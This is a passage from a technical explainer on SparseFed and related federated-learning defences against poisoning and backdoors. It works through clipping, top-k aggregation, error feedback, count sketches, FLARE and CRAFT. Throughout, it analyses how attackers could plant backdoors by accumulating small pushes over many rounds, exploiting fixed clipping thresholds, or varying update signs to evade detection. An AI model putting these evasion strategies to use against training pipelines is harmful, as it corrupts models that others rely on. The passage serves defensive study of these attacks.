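Top-k keeps the server from applying the attacker's entry for two rounds. The server resets the honest entries to zero each time it applies them, while the attacker's entry keeps growing. In round three the attacker's entry reaches 0.6, the largest in the memory, and the server applies all of it. Plain averaging of the clipped updates would have moved the parameter by 0.2 in each round and also reached 0.6, so top-k delayed the attack without weakening it.

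After three rounds, the honest devices' small update to parameter 5 has still not been applied, and the error memory holds 0.24 for it. The selection rule ranks entries only by size, so it does not distinguish a weak honest signal from a clipped attack. Removing the error memory would permanently block the attack in this example, but parameter 5 would also never change.

### When honest updates cancel the push

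The attacker succeeds in the example because the four honest devices all send zero for parameter 4. If each sent −0.25 instead, together they would contribute −0.2 to the average and cancel the attacker's 0.2, so the entry in the memory would stay at zero in every round. If each sent −0.05, the attacker's gain would fall to 0.16 per round. Its entry would still be applied in round three, but at 0.48 instead of 0.60.

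Random disagreement among honest devices helps less against an attacker. If their entries for a parameter vary in sign from round to round, the sum over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while a steady push grows in proportion to $T$. Rothchild and colleagues give this as part of the reason error feedback works so well, since it recovers a signal that is spread over many rounds and looks like noise in any one of them. An attacker who pushes steadily in one direction supplies such a signal.

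Honest devices also have no new error to correct while the attacker's push waits in the memory, because the push has not yet changed the model. At that stage, their updates oppose it only if their data already pulls the parameter the other way. Once the server has applied the push, devices with correctly labelled examples of the attacker's inputs will have errors on those examples and send updates that counteract it. But this correction must also pass through top-k. In the example, if the attacker has stopped and each honest device then sends −0.05 on parameter 4, the correction grows by only 0.04 per round and needs more than ten rounds to compete with entries of 0.48 and 0.44.

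In the only experiment that bears on this delay, Panda and colleagues planted a backdoor in a word predictor with a short attack, then let honest training continue. The backdoor faded faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, despite the delay. The researchers did not tune k for that model.

### What momentum adds

Momentum keeps the model moving in directions that recent rounds agreed on. With $\mu = 0.9$, an aggregate contributes its full size in its own round, 0.9 of that in the next, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. If nothing interrupts the series, these contributions sum to ten times the original aggregate.

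SparseFed does interrupt it, by clearing momentum in step 6. Lin and colleagues introduced this measure as momentum factor masking. By the time a delayed entry reaches the model, its momentum may date from a much earlier version of the model and could move the parameter in the wrong direction. The server therefore clears the momentum of each parameter it has just changed.

If k equals the number of parameters, the server applies and clears every coordinate in every round, so no momentum carries over. SparseFed is then equivalent to clipping without momentum, which Panda and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, neither the honest devices nor the attackers could train the model properly. Test accuracy fell by 31 points to 53 per cent, and attack accuracy fell by 61 points to 4.6 per cent.

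Researchers disagree about whether to apply momentum before or after the selection. Lin and colleagues apply it before, because otherwise an entry that has waited many rounds would lose the extra weight that momentum should have given it. *Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization* (2021) reports the opposite preference. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 92.96 per cent accuracy with selection first and 90.78 per cent with momentum first. The momentum-first figure varied by about two points between runs, so the difference is not large. Each machine in that test also made its own selection, whereas SparseFed selects from the aggregate. The result is a reason to try both orders in SparseFed, but it doesn't prove that step 4 is wrong.

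Momentum shortens the delay before the attacker's entry is applied. In the six-parameter example with $\mu = 0.9$, the entry in the memory is 0.20 in round one and 0.58 in round two, since the second round adds $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.38$. It is therefore applied one round earlier than without momentum. Even an attacker who takes part only in round one succeeds, because the leftover momentum raises the entry to 0.38 in round two and 0.54 in round three.

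Clearing the momentum has mixed effects here. If it were not cleared, the honest entries would also build up and the steady attacker would have to wait until round four, but by then its entry would have grown to 1.81, about three times as large. Panda and colleagues kept momentum because it improved training, and they did not analyse its effect on robustness.

### The attacker's trade-off

A real backdoor usually involves many parameters, and here the combination of clipping and top-k is more restrictive than in the example. Suppose that $a$ of the $n$ devices in a round are attackers who send the same update. After clipping, their part of the average has a length of at most $aL/n$. If they spread it evenly over $m$ parameters with an entry of size $c$ on each, its length is $c\sqrt{m}$, so

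$$c = \frac{aL}{n\sqrt{m}}.$$

With two attackers among 100 devices and $L = 5$, the total is 0.1. The attackers can push one parameter by 0.1, 100 parameters by 0.01 each, or 10,000 by 0.001 each. If they push only a few parameters, the changes may be large enough for the server to select, but they affect little of the model. Spreading the push over many parameters could change more of the model, but each entry may be too small for the server to select.

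Attackers cannot avoid the problem by spreading their update unevenly. If an entry must exceed some size $\tau$ to rank among the $k$ largest, attackers whose part of the average has length $A$ can reach that size on at most $(A/\tau)^2$ parameters. Suppose the honest devices' part has length 1 and is spread evenly over 5,000 parameters, so each entry is about 0.014. With $k = 5{,}000$ and $A = 0.1$, the attackers can match that size on about 50 other parameters, or 1 per cent of the $k$ places.

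Whether 50 parameters are enough depends on the model and the backdoor. Panda and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers' updates were far sparser than honest ones, with most entries close to zero. Such an attacker already concentrates its changes on relatively few parameters, so it loses less by restricting them to even fewer.

The error memory loosens the trade-off by letting attackers build up a small push over many rounds. A push of 0.001 on each of 10,000 parameters is much too small to be selected over honest entries of 0.014 in a single round. If the attackers repeat it and nothing opposes it, the accumulated push passes 0.014 after 15 rounds. Attackers can then choose between a narrow push that is applied quickly and a wide one that takes longer, and in a training run of thousands of rounds they may be able to wait.

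The trade-off also weakens late in training, when honest updates shrink but a fixed clipping threshold does not. If the honest part of the average has a length of 0.02, its entries on 5,000 parameters are about 0.0003 each. The attackers' part, with a length of 0.1 spread over 5,000 parameters they choose, has entries of about 0.0014 and fills all the top-k places. Top-k still confines the attackers to 5,000 of the 6.6 million parameters each round, but it no longer favours the honest devices. Scaling the threshold with the learning rate would reduce this weakness in SparseFed, as it does in clipping alone.

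### Top-k without clipping

Without clipping, the trade-off disappears because an attacker can enlarge every entry at once. In the example with 5,000 places, two attackers who multiply their updates by 20 increase their total length from 0.1 to 2. They could then match the honest entries on about 20,000 parameters, four times as many as the server will change.

Panda and colleagues confirmed the problem on CIFAR-10, again with 100 of 10,000 devices compromised. The attackers used projected gradient descent, training on mislabelled images and repeatedly shortening their update to the permitted length. Top-k stopped the attack completely with a clipping threshold of 3, but without clipping the model gave the attackers' labels to every image they had chosen.

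The experiment is strong evidence that top-k needs clipping, but weaker evidence of how much top-k adds to clipping, because a clipping threshold of 3 is strict enough to weaken attacks by itself. The tests at a threshold of 5 are better evidence of what top-k adds, because clipping alone failed there against colluding devices.

### The premise that attackers need different parameters

Limiting the size of the attackers' entries only helps if honest devices' updates put other coordinates in the top k. Panda and colleagues argue that they will. Attackers want the model to do something that most devices' data does not support, so their updates must point in a different direction from the majority's. The server will therefore usually not change the parameters that the attackers need to change.

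The second step doesn't necessarily follow from the first, because updates can point in different directions and still change the same parameters. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but both change the same two parameters. Attackers could in principle plant a backdoor by adjusting parameters that honest devices are also changing. The server would then select those parameters even if the attackers' entries were small. Honest entries could still outweigh the attackers' entries in the average, but top-k does nothing to strengthen that protection.

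Panda and colleagues tested the premise indirectly, without measuring how much the two sets of parameters overlap. They gave the attackers a perfect forecast of which k parameters the server was about to change, which no real attacker is likely to have. The attackers confined their updates to those parameters and used the full length that clipping allowed, but this improved the attack only negligibly. The parameters that mattered most to the honest devices were evidently of little use for planting that backdoor, at least within the clipping threshold.

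The attackers in that experiment used the parameters that the honest devices chose. They did not try pushing on a few parameters that honest devices barely use until the change accumulated in memory was large enough to be applied. The six-parameter example suggests that this could work when nothing opposes the push, and neither the premise nor the experiment rules it out.

Relying on this premise also disadvantages honest people with unusual data. Their updates differ from the majority's for legitimate reasons, but if they need parameters that few others use, their contributions stay in the memory alongside the attackers'. If someone takes part only once and no one similar joins later rounds, the entry they contribute may never grow large enough to reach the model.

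## Choosing k and what it costs in accuracy and convergence

A smaller k leaves attackers fewer parameters to change, but it also holds back more of what honest devices have learned. To find a workable value, Panda and colleagues measure how much of an ordinary gradient top-k would discard. Their measure is absolute mass, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The operator decides how large a loss is tolerable and then proceeds as follows:

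1. Set $k = d/r$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $r$ is the number of rounds that one pass through the training data takes.
2. Compute gradients on several random batches of data.
3. Apply top-k to each gradient and average the mass that it discards.
4. Stop if the loss is tolerable. Otherwise raise k by another $d/r$ and return to step 2.

For example, the gradient $(0.50, -0.30, 0.10, 0.05, -0.03, 0.02)$ has a mass (the sum of its absolute values) of 1. Keeping only the largest entry by absolute value loses 50 per cent of the mass, keeping the largest two loses 20 per cent and keeping the largest three loses 10 per cent. With a tolerance of 15 per cent and steps of one, the search ends at $k = 3$.

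Panda and colleagues call this a binary search, which would halve the range of candidates at each step, but their pseudocode increases k in equal steps. An operator can avoid searching by sorting a gradient's entries by size and adding them up from the largest, which gives the discarded mass for every possible k at once. The pseudocode also compares the tolerance with the discarded mass itself, although the accompanying theory treats the loss as a fraction. Dividing the discarded mass by the gradient's total mass fixes this and keeps the same tolerance from becoming laxer as gradients shrink during training.

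The starting value $d/r$ lets the server change every parameter once per pass through the data. For FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, Panda and colleagues trained a model of 40 million parameters in a single pass of 1,000 rounds, so the search starts at 40,000, which is also the k they report in the main text. On CIFAR-10, a pass takes 100 rounds and the model has 6,568,640 parameters, so the search starts at about 65,700. The search only increases k, so this pseudocode could not have produced the values they report for CIFAR-10, which are 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000.

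The procedure also measures fresh gradients, while the server applies top-k to its error memory. That memory contains what earlier rounds left out, so its mass is probably spread over more parameters. If so, top-k leaves out more than the procedure measures. Panda and colleagues say that one device is enough to tune k and that the same k works across datasets for a given model design. With non-IID data, however, one device's gradient may be far more concentrated than the average over 100 devices.

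### When k is too small or too large

With $k = 1{,}000$, the server makes at most 2.4 million parameter changes over 2,400 rounds of CIFAR-10 training, so at least 63 per cent of the parameters keep their random initial values. As $k$ approaches zero, the model stops changing.

A very large k causes trouble through momentum, because the server clears a parameter's momentum each time it changes that parameter. Suppose honest devices push a parameter steadily in one direction and the server changes it once every $m$ rounds. With $\mu = 0.9$, momentum multiplies the total movement by

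$$10\left(1 - \frac{9\,(1 - 0.9^m)}{m}\right)$$

compared with training without momentum. If the server changed all the parameters in turn, each would wait about 131 rounds at $k = 50{,}000$ and gain a factor of 9.3, close to the full ten. At $k = 400{,}000$, the largest value Panda and colleagues list among those they tested, the wait would be 16 rounds and the factor 5.4. At $k = d$ the factor is 1. In practice the parameters with the largest entries come up most often, so they lose the most momentum.

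This explains why training stalled at $k = d$, where test accuracy fell as low as 44 per cent in one experiment. The learning rate may account for part of the drop. Panda and colleagues tuned it for ordinary federated averaging with momentum and reused it throughout, although removing momentum makes the steps up to ten times smaller. An operator who wants a large k should retune the learning rate or stop clearing the momentum.

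### Accuracy with no attacker

Panda and colleagues measured how much the defence reduces performance on CIFAR-10 when there are no attackers. Each figure is an average over three runs of 2,400 rounds.

| Setting | Parameters changed per round | Test accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Clipping alone | 100% | 88.0% | 2.0 |
| SparseFed, $k = 50{,}000$ | 0.76% | 87.0% | 3.0 |
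| SparseFed, $k = 5{,}000$ | 0.076% | 83.2% | 6.8 |
| SparseFed, $k = 1{,}000$ | 0.015% | 79.8% | 10.2 |

At $k = 1{,}000$, the model makes twice as many mistakes as the undefended one. The introduction to the SparseFed paper still puts the accuracy loss at no more than 1 per cent, but the table it cites does not report test accuracy. The figures fit that claim only if $k = 50{,}000$ is compared with clipping alone.

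The paper also leaves unclear which of these accuracies goes with its main robustness results. For CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, Panda and colleagues give $k = 1{,}000$ in the main text, but in the appendix they give 5,000 for most experiments and 50,000 for a comparison of two ways of implementing the defence. For FEMNIST, the main text gives 40,000 and the appendix mentions 400,000. The protection they report on CIFAR-10 may therefore have reduced accuracy by 10.2 points or by 6.8, and it may not extend to the 87.0 per cent model.

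Longer training might narrow the gap, since every run stopped after 2,400 rounds. Panda and colleagues support this possibility with a theorem that SparseFed converges "asymptotically at the SGD rate". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is ordinary training on randomly sampled data.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem comes from Karimireddy and colleagues, who proved it for training with error feedback in general. It rests on these assumptions:

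- The loss $f$ is smooth, so its gradient changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance between two models.
- The sampled gradients are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average, and their expected squared length is at most $\sigma^2$.
- Top-k always keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of a vector's squared length.

Panda and colleagues add that each device takes only one training step per round. With a constant learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T+1}$, training for $T$ rounds then satisfies

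$$\min_{t \le T}\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\theta_t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T+1}}\left(2 f_0 + \frac{\ell\sigma^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}\cdot\frac{(2\ell\sigma)^2}{T+1},$$

where $f_0$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Apart from the arrangement of the factors, this is the original form. The version in the SparseFed paper drops the square on the left, replaces the loss gap with a difference between parameters, and lets the learning rate shrink from round to round, which the original proof does not cover.

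The left side is the smallest expected squared gradient length across all rounds. A gradient of zero means no small change to the model would lower the loss to first order. The theorem guarantees that training passes close to such a point at some stage, but not that the final model is there or that it does well on test images.

The first term on the right is what ordinary training would give, up to a constant factor, and it halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The second term comes from compression and falls faster, in proportion to $1/T$. With enough rounds the first term dominates, hence the word "asymptotically".

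The factor $1/\delta^2$ comes from the error memory. If the server releases only a fraction $\delta$ of the memory each round, the memory can build up to roughly $1/\delta$ rounds' worth of gradients. The model lags behind an uncompressed one by the contents of the memory, and smoothness limits the resulting gradient error to $\ell$ times that lag. Squaring this bound gives the factor $\ell^2/\delta^2$.

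### What the theorem allows after 2,400 rounds

Top-k is least effective when all entries of a vector have the same size. It then keeps exactly $k/d$ of the squared length, so the guaranteed value is $\delta = k/d$. To see the scale, set $\ell$, $\sigma$ and $f_0$ to 1. After 2,400 rounds the first term is 0.05, and the compression term is as follows:

| k | $1/\delta^2$ | Compression term | Whole bound with the best learning rate |
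|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 million | 71,900 | 9.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 million | 2,870 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 17,000 | 28.5 | 0.69 |

Any bound above 1 is uninformative here, because the assumptions already limit the squared gradient to $\sigma^2 = 1$. The last column uses a more general form of the theorem, which holds for any constant learning rate, with the rate that minimizes the bound. Even with that rate, only $k = 50{,}000$ gives a bound below 1, and that bound is only slightly informative.

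Waiting for the asymptotic stage is not realistic either. In Karimireddy and colleagues' formula, the compression term shrinks to the size of the first term only after on the order of $1/\delta^4$ rounds, which is hundreds of millions of rounds at $k = 50{,}000$. They remark that the term becomes negligible after about $1/\delta^2$ rounds, but by their formula it is still about $4\ell^2\sigma^2$ at that point.

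A sharper estimate of $\delta$ would not change this. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) takes the discarded share of the squared length to be $(1-k/d)^2$ instead of $1-k/d$, which would roughly double $\delta$ and cut $1/\delta^2$ to about a quarter of its value. But that share cannot hold for every vector, since keeping one entry of $(1, 1)$ discards half of the squared length and the formula gives a quarter.

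Real gradients are usually far from the worst case. If the k largest entries held half of the squared length in every round, $1/\delta^2$ would be 4 and the compression term about 0.003, well below the first term. The server can check this by logging the share of the memory's squared length that top-k keeps each round. The accuracy figures suggest that CIFAR-10 lies between the extremes, since $k = 50{,}000$ lowered accuracy by only one point more than clipping alone did.

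### Clipping breaks an assumption

The theorem also leaves out momentum and clipping, although SparseFed uses both. Clipping makes the honest average biased, so the assumption of unbiased gradients no longer holds. Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Clip21*, show how badly this can go with two devices and one parameter $x$. In a version with specific numbers, the devices have the losses

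$$\tfrac{3}{2}x^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 .$$

Their average is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. If training starts at $x = 100$, the gradients are 300 and −100. A clipping threshold of 1 turns them into 1 and −1, which cancel, so the model stays at 100 forever although the true average gradient there is 100. Error feedback after the averaging does not help, because clipping has already discarded the gradients' magnitudes before the server computes the aggregate.

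This case is contrived. On CIFAR-10, clipping at a threshold of 5 lowered accuracy by at most two points, less than top-k did at the smaller values of k. If the threshold is so high that it never shortens an honest update, the omission does not affect honest training. Recent proofs often make that assumption or a similar one. For example, *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) proves convergence for a private system that combines top-k with clipping, but assumes IID data, so that every device's expected gradient equals the overall gradient.

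### More training on each device

The limit of one training step matters because phones in deployed systems usually take several steps per upload to save communication. On non-IID data, each device's model then moves towards its own optimum, an effect called client drift. Panda and colleagues tested longer local training on CIFAR-10 without any defence or attacker. Test accuracy was 90 per cent with one pass over each device's data, 89.6 per cent with two, and 10 per cent with five, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes.

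The set-up probably explains much of the collapse. Each device had only five images of one class, so repeated passes taught the model little except to give the same answer every time. Five passes worked well in Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiments, where each device had more varied data. But neither the theorem nor the CIFAR-10 experiments with SparseFed cover the way most phones would train.

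### Error feedback on non-IID data

Theoretical results confirm that biased compression such as top-k needs error feedback in federated learning. *Analysis of Error Feedback in Federated Non-Convex Optimization with Biased Compression* (2022) proves that without it, the convergence bound contains an error that never vanishes. *Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025), which studies a setting where updates also arrive late, finds that compressing without error feedback can do substantial damage when devices' data differs greatly.

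The 2022 analysis finds that when each device keeps its own error-feedback memory, training slows down if only some devices take part in a round, because a device that returns after a long absence adds corrections meant for a much older model. Redie, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *SA-PEF*, report that on non-IID data the stored error can also fade slowly and stall the early rounds. They have each device apply part of its stored error before it starts training, and prove convergence with partial participation, but only down to a floor that depends on sampling noise and on how much the devices differ. *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that the memory on each device also takes as much space as the model itself.

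SparseFed's single memory on the server avoids these problems. With a single training step and no clipping, the average gradient from randomly chosen devices is unbiased however much their data differs. The differences only add noise, which raises $\sigma^2$ in the theorem. But the average becomes biased if some kinds of device are available more often than others, for example because their owners charge their phones while training runs.

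### Error feedback for clipping

Error feedback can also correct clipping, but it has to act before the averaging. In Clip21, the method of Khirirat and colleagues, each device $i$ keeps a running estimate $v_i$ of its own gradient and sends only the clipped difference between the two. The estimate then changes by what the device sent:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \mathrm{clip}_L\big(\nabla f_i(\theta) - v_i\big).$$

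The server moves the model by the average of the estimates. In the example that got stuck at $x = 100$, the estimates start at zero and grow by 1 per round in opposite directions, so they cancel for the first 100 rounds. The second device's estimate then reaches its true gradient of −100, while the first device's estimate continues towards 300. From round 101 the average is positive and the model begins to move towards zero. Once each estimate is within $L$ of the gradient, clipping has no further effect.

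Khirirat and colleagues prove that the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, as it does without clipping. They assume that every device takes part in every round and computes its gradient from all its data, but not that gradients are bounded or that devices have similar data. The rate is the same in an extension where devices also compress what they send, for example with top-k.

The second of those assumptions is essential. Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025), in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates*, prove that Clip21 can fail to converge when devices estimate their gradients from random samples. In a small simulation, it drifted away from the solution even when started close to it, and adding devices did not help. They fix this by having each device average its gradients over several rounds before computing the difference. The server also averages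 what it receives over time, which dampens any noise added for privacy. With both changes, they prove convergence at the best possible rate however much the devices differ, again without assuming bounded gradients.

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) replaces clipping with smoothed normalisation, which keeps updates below a fixed length without a sharp cut-off, and combines it with error feedback. According to a 2025 analysis by Islamov and colleagues, this kind of method can also fail when gradients come from random samples.

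Infrequent participation is the bigger obstacle for phones. A phone with five photographs can use all its data for each gradient, but it may take part only once or twice. In the stuck example, the estimates need 101 rounds before the model moves. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) analyses rounds in which only some devices take part, but still uses gradients computed from all of a device's data. These methods are much better suited to hospitals or laboratories that join every round.

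Clip21 also weakens clipping as a defence. The threshold limits how much a device's estimate can change in one round, but not how large the estimate can become. With $L = 1$, an attacker that sends an update of length 1 in the same direction for 300 rounds ends up with an estimate of length 300, and the server includes it in the average from then on. Plain clipping would have limited the attacker's contribution to length 1 in each round. Khirirat and colleagues explicitly assume that all devices are trustworthy.

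In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) add malicious devices to the proof and replace the plain average of the estimates with a robust aggregation rule. This rule protects against attackers, while clipping serves privacy, and they switch clipping off when no privacy noise is needed. Training then approaches a good solution only up to an error that more rounds do not reduce. The error is proportional to the malicious share of devices and to how much honest devices' gradients differ.

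The experiments divided a dataset of handwritten digits equally among 20 honest devices. The malicious devices either sent the honest average multiplied by −10 or trained on wrong labels, and the new method matched or beat two alternatives in test accuracy. These attacks were untargeted, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. The method also does not include top-k, and an operator who adopted it would have to give the aggregation rule each device's update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

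## Running the defence with compressed uploads and secure aggregation

Applying top-k to the aggregate does not shrink uploads. The server needs every entry of the average to find the largest ones, so each device sends one number per parameter, even though the server will use only a small fraction of them. For the CIFAR-10 model with 6.6 million parameters, each upload is about 26 megabytes at four bytes per number. *FetchSGD* assumes slow connections of about one megabit per second, at which each upload would take three and a half minutes.

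### Sending a sketch instead of the full update

Panda and colleagues give a second version of SparseFed for this reason. Each device clips its gradient and then compresses it into a count sketch, the data structure behind FetchSGD. A count sketch is a table of counters with $r$ rows and $c$ columns. Each row $j$ has two random functions that all devices share: $b_j$ assigns every parameter to a column, and $s_j$ gives it a sign, $+1$ or $-1$. The device adds every entry of its vector $x$, with that sign, to one counter in each row:

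$$S[j, b] = \sum_{i:\, b_j(i) = b} s_j(i)\, x_i .$$

To estimate entry $i$, the server looks up its counter in every row, undoes the sign and takes the median:

$$\hat x_i = \mathrm{median}_j \; s_j(i)\, S[j, b_j(i)] .$$

Suppose a vector has the entries 8, 1, −1 and 2, and the sketch has three rows. In row one, the 8 shares a counter with the 1, which the sketch assigns a negative sign, so the counter holds 8 − 1 = 7. In row two, the 8 shares a counter with the 2, and the 1 shares one with the −1, which the sketch assigns a negative sign. In row three, the 8 and the 1 each have their own counter.

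| Row | Estimate of the entry 8 | Estimate of the entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −7 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Median | 8 | 1 |

This sketch is larger than the vector, but a useful one has far fewer counters than the model has parameters, so many entries share each counter. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, leaving a typical error in each row of about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{c}$. With $c = 650{,}000$ columns and a vector of length 1, the error is about 0.0012. If 50,000 entries are equal in size and the rest are zero, each of the 50,000 is 0.0045, well above the error. If all 6.6 million are equal in size, each is 0.0004, well below it. A sketch therefore finds roughly the same top k as the full vector only if some entries are much larger than the rest, which FetchSGD's convergence theorems assume. Panda and colleagues' argument that the sketched version inherits the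 robustness of top-k depends on the same condition.

Sketches suit federated learning because they are linear, so adding the sketches of two updates gives the sketch of their sum. The server can add up the devices' sketches, keep its momentum and error memory as sketches too, and recover individual entries only when it picks the k largest.

Linearity also helps with clipping. In the listing by Panda and colleagues the device clips before it sketches, and a compromised device can skip that step. But the squares of the counters in any one row add up, on average, to the squared length of the update:

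$$\mathbb{E}\sum_b S[j,b]^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 ,$$

because the cross terms have random signs and average to zero. A server that receives each sketch separately can use this to estimate the update's length, and it can clip by multiplying the whole table by the same factor. An attacker who knows the random functions could choose large entries that cancel inside the table and make the update look short. That gains nothing, since the server works only from the table and the cancelled entries never reach the model.

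After the FetchSGD server applies an entry, it has to remove that entry from the memory, and the method it uses could change how the defence behaves. The listing subtracts the entry, but in the FetchSGD experiments the server set the affected counters to zero, which made training more stable. Zeroing a counter also erases every other entry stored in it. With $k = 50{,}000$ and 650,000 columns, the server would wipe about 7 per cent of each row in every round, so a small entry would last about 13 rounds in any one row. Neither an attacker nor an honest person with unusual data could then build up a small push over hundreds of rounds.

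### How much bandwidth sketches save

FetchSGD reports the fullest measurements, from fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The training data were conversations between people playing invented characters, divided among 17,568 devices that each took part once. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Upload reduction | Download reduction | Overall reduction |
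|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 14.9 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Large sketch, $k = 50{,}000$ | 14.8 | 10× | 2.4× | 3.9× |
| Small sketch, $k = 25{,}000$ | 15.8 | 100× | 3.8× | 7.3× |
| Two training steps per upload | 16.3 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Each device sends its own top 500,000 | 17.1 | 248× | 3.6× | 7.1× |
| Each device sends its own top 50,000 | 19.3 | 2,490× | 30.3× | 60× |

The large sketch did not reduce quality. Downloads shrink less than uploads because a device that joins has to fetch every parameter that has changed since it last had the model. The figures slightly overstate the compression from the sparse methods because they leave out the data needed to identify which parameters changed.

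Panda and colleagues tested the sketched SparseFed on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50{,}000$, a clipping threshold of 5 and colluding attackers who wanted 500 images mislabelled. It cut total communication tenfold and withstood the attack about as well as the version with full uploads. Each attack's score was the share of the data it poisoned divided by the share of devices the attackers controlled. Among attacks that lowered test accuracy by no more than 5 points, the best scored 0.05 against this defence and 0.5 against clipping alone. If 100 of the 10,000 devices are compromised, those scores correspond to about 25 and 250 of the 500 images.

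Because sketched uploads are small, a phone can also send the raw gradient from a single training step instead of an update already scaled by the learning rate. Honest uploads then shrink less late in training, so a fixed clipping threshold loosens less relative to them. The server multiplies the gradients by the learning rate as they enter the memory, so an entry stored early in training keeps the higher rate from that time until the server applies it.

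### When each device picks its own top k

The last two rows of the GPT-2 table show the more common way to save bandwidth, in which each device sends only the k largest entries of its own update. This doesn't defend against poisoning, because an attacker who picks its own top k can send whichever entries it wants changed. In SparseFed, the server applies an attacker's entries only if they outrank those of the honest devices. When devices choose their own entries, the summed update is often not sparse either. FetchSGD gave each device images from a single class, and the devices chose such different parameters that the sum changed nearly all of them, which almost eliminated the download savings.

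Clipping still limits how far the attackers can move the average, but fewer honest entries offset theirs. If each of 100 devices sends 1 per cent of its entries, a parameter receives one entry per round on average. Two colluding devices that send the same parameter will therefore often outnumber the honest devices there, although they are only 2 per cent of the round. The server could also apply top-k to the sum, so that a parameter would again have to rank among the largest to be updated. Each parameter's honest total would still lack the contributions of devices where it ranked just below the top k.

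Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, work out this arithmetic for recommender systems. There the sparsity comes from the data: a user's device computes changes only for the items that the user has bought or clicked on. Suppose an aggregation rule fails once attackers supply a fraction $\alpha$ of the updates to an item. If $m$ attackers all update an item that has $x$ honest users, they break the rule when

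$$\frac{m}{x + m} \ge \alpha, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad x \le m\,\frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha} .$$

The median fails at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, so an item is safe only if it has more honest users than there are attackers. On data from Steam, a shop for computer games, an attacker with 5 per cent of the accounts could send 197 malicious updates to any item, and 97 per cent of the items had fewer than 200 interactions. The median, which tolerates almost half the devices being malicious in ordinary federated learning, therefore protects only the few most popular games. Plain averaging is weaker still, because a single account can stop an item from being learned by sending the exact opposite of the honest total, if it knows that total and nobody clips its update.

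Those are worst cases, in which attackers see every honest update and update every item themselves. Zhang and colleagues also built attacks that don't need that knowledge, and attacks that limit how many items each account updates, since an account that rates the whole catalogue is easy to spot. They report that a few malicious accounts can keep even a defended recommender from converging. An attacker targeting a shop's recommender can get more accounts by signing up for them.

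Sparse uploads also weaken defences that compare whole updates. If two devices send entirely different parameters, the squared distance between their updates is

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 ,$$

which depends on their lengths but not on what either device is trying to do. A filter such as Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, then has very little to go on. A parameter-by-parameter median fails differently: if fewer than half of the devices send a parameter and the server counts the others as zero, the median is zero.

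Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification Under Siege*, propose a defence for this setting called FLARE. It compares which parameters the devices chose. For two devices with sets of chosen parameters $M_i$ and $M_j$, it computes the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(M_i, M_j) = \frac{|M_i \cap M_j|}{|M_i \cup M_j|},$$

so two devices that choose parameters 1–4 and 2–5 score $3/5 = 0.6$. The server averages each device's similarity to all the others and drops any device that scores below 0.6 times the midpoint between the highest and lowest averages. Next, it compares the signs of the remaining updates on the parameters that each pair has in common and looks for clusters of devices that agree suspiciously well.

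The defence against collusion depends mostly on the second check. In an example from Jin and colleagues, 8 of 20 devices are malicious. If those eight all choose the same parameters, each has a similarity of 1 to seven of the other 19 devices. Its average similarity is therefore at least 0.37, and it passes the first check even if no honest device chose any of the same parameters. In their CIFAR-10 example, the malicious devices agreed on signs far more than the honest ones did, which gave the second check a difference to detect. An attacker who knows about this check could give each device slightly different signs to try to evade it. Jin and colleagues report that FLARE does better than existing defences, but they designed and tested it for untargeted attacks, so it may miss backdoors.

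*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) proposes using the compression itself to detect attackers. In its method, CRAFT, the server recompresses each update it receives and records the effects, including how much the update is distorted, how far its direction turns and how small the file becomes. The server then gives less weight to devices whose results lie far from those of the majority and takes a weighted median of the updates.

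CRAFT works better with compressors that guarantee a maximum error on each entry than with top-k, which gives the server little information for telling attackers from honest devices. If top-k keeps a fraction $p$ of an update's squared length, the relative distortion is $\sqrt{1-p}$ and the cosine similarity between the update and its compressed version is $\sqrt{p}$, so both measurements depend only on $p$.

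In the tests, 9 of 25 devices were malicious. Across three datasets and six untargeted attacks, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. This makes it competitive with the six older rules tested, but not clearly better. All devices had IID data, the condition under which honest updates are most similar, and data on phones is not IID.

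FLARE and CRAFT both require access to every device's update, while sketches and top-k on the aggregate require only the sum of the updates. This difference matters if the operator also wants to keep individual updates private.

### What secure aggregation hides

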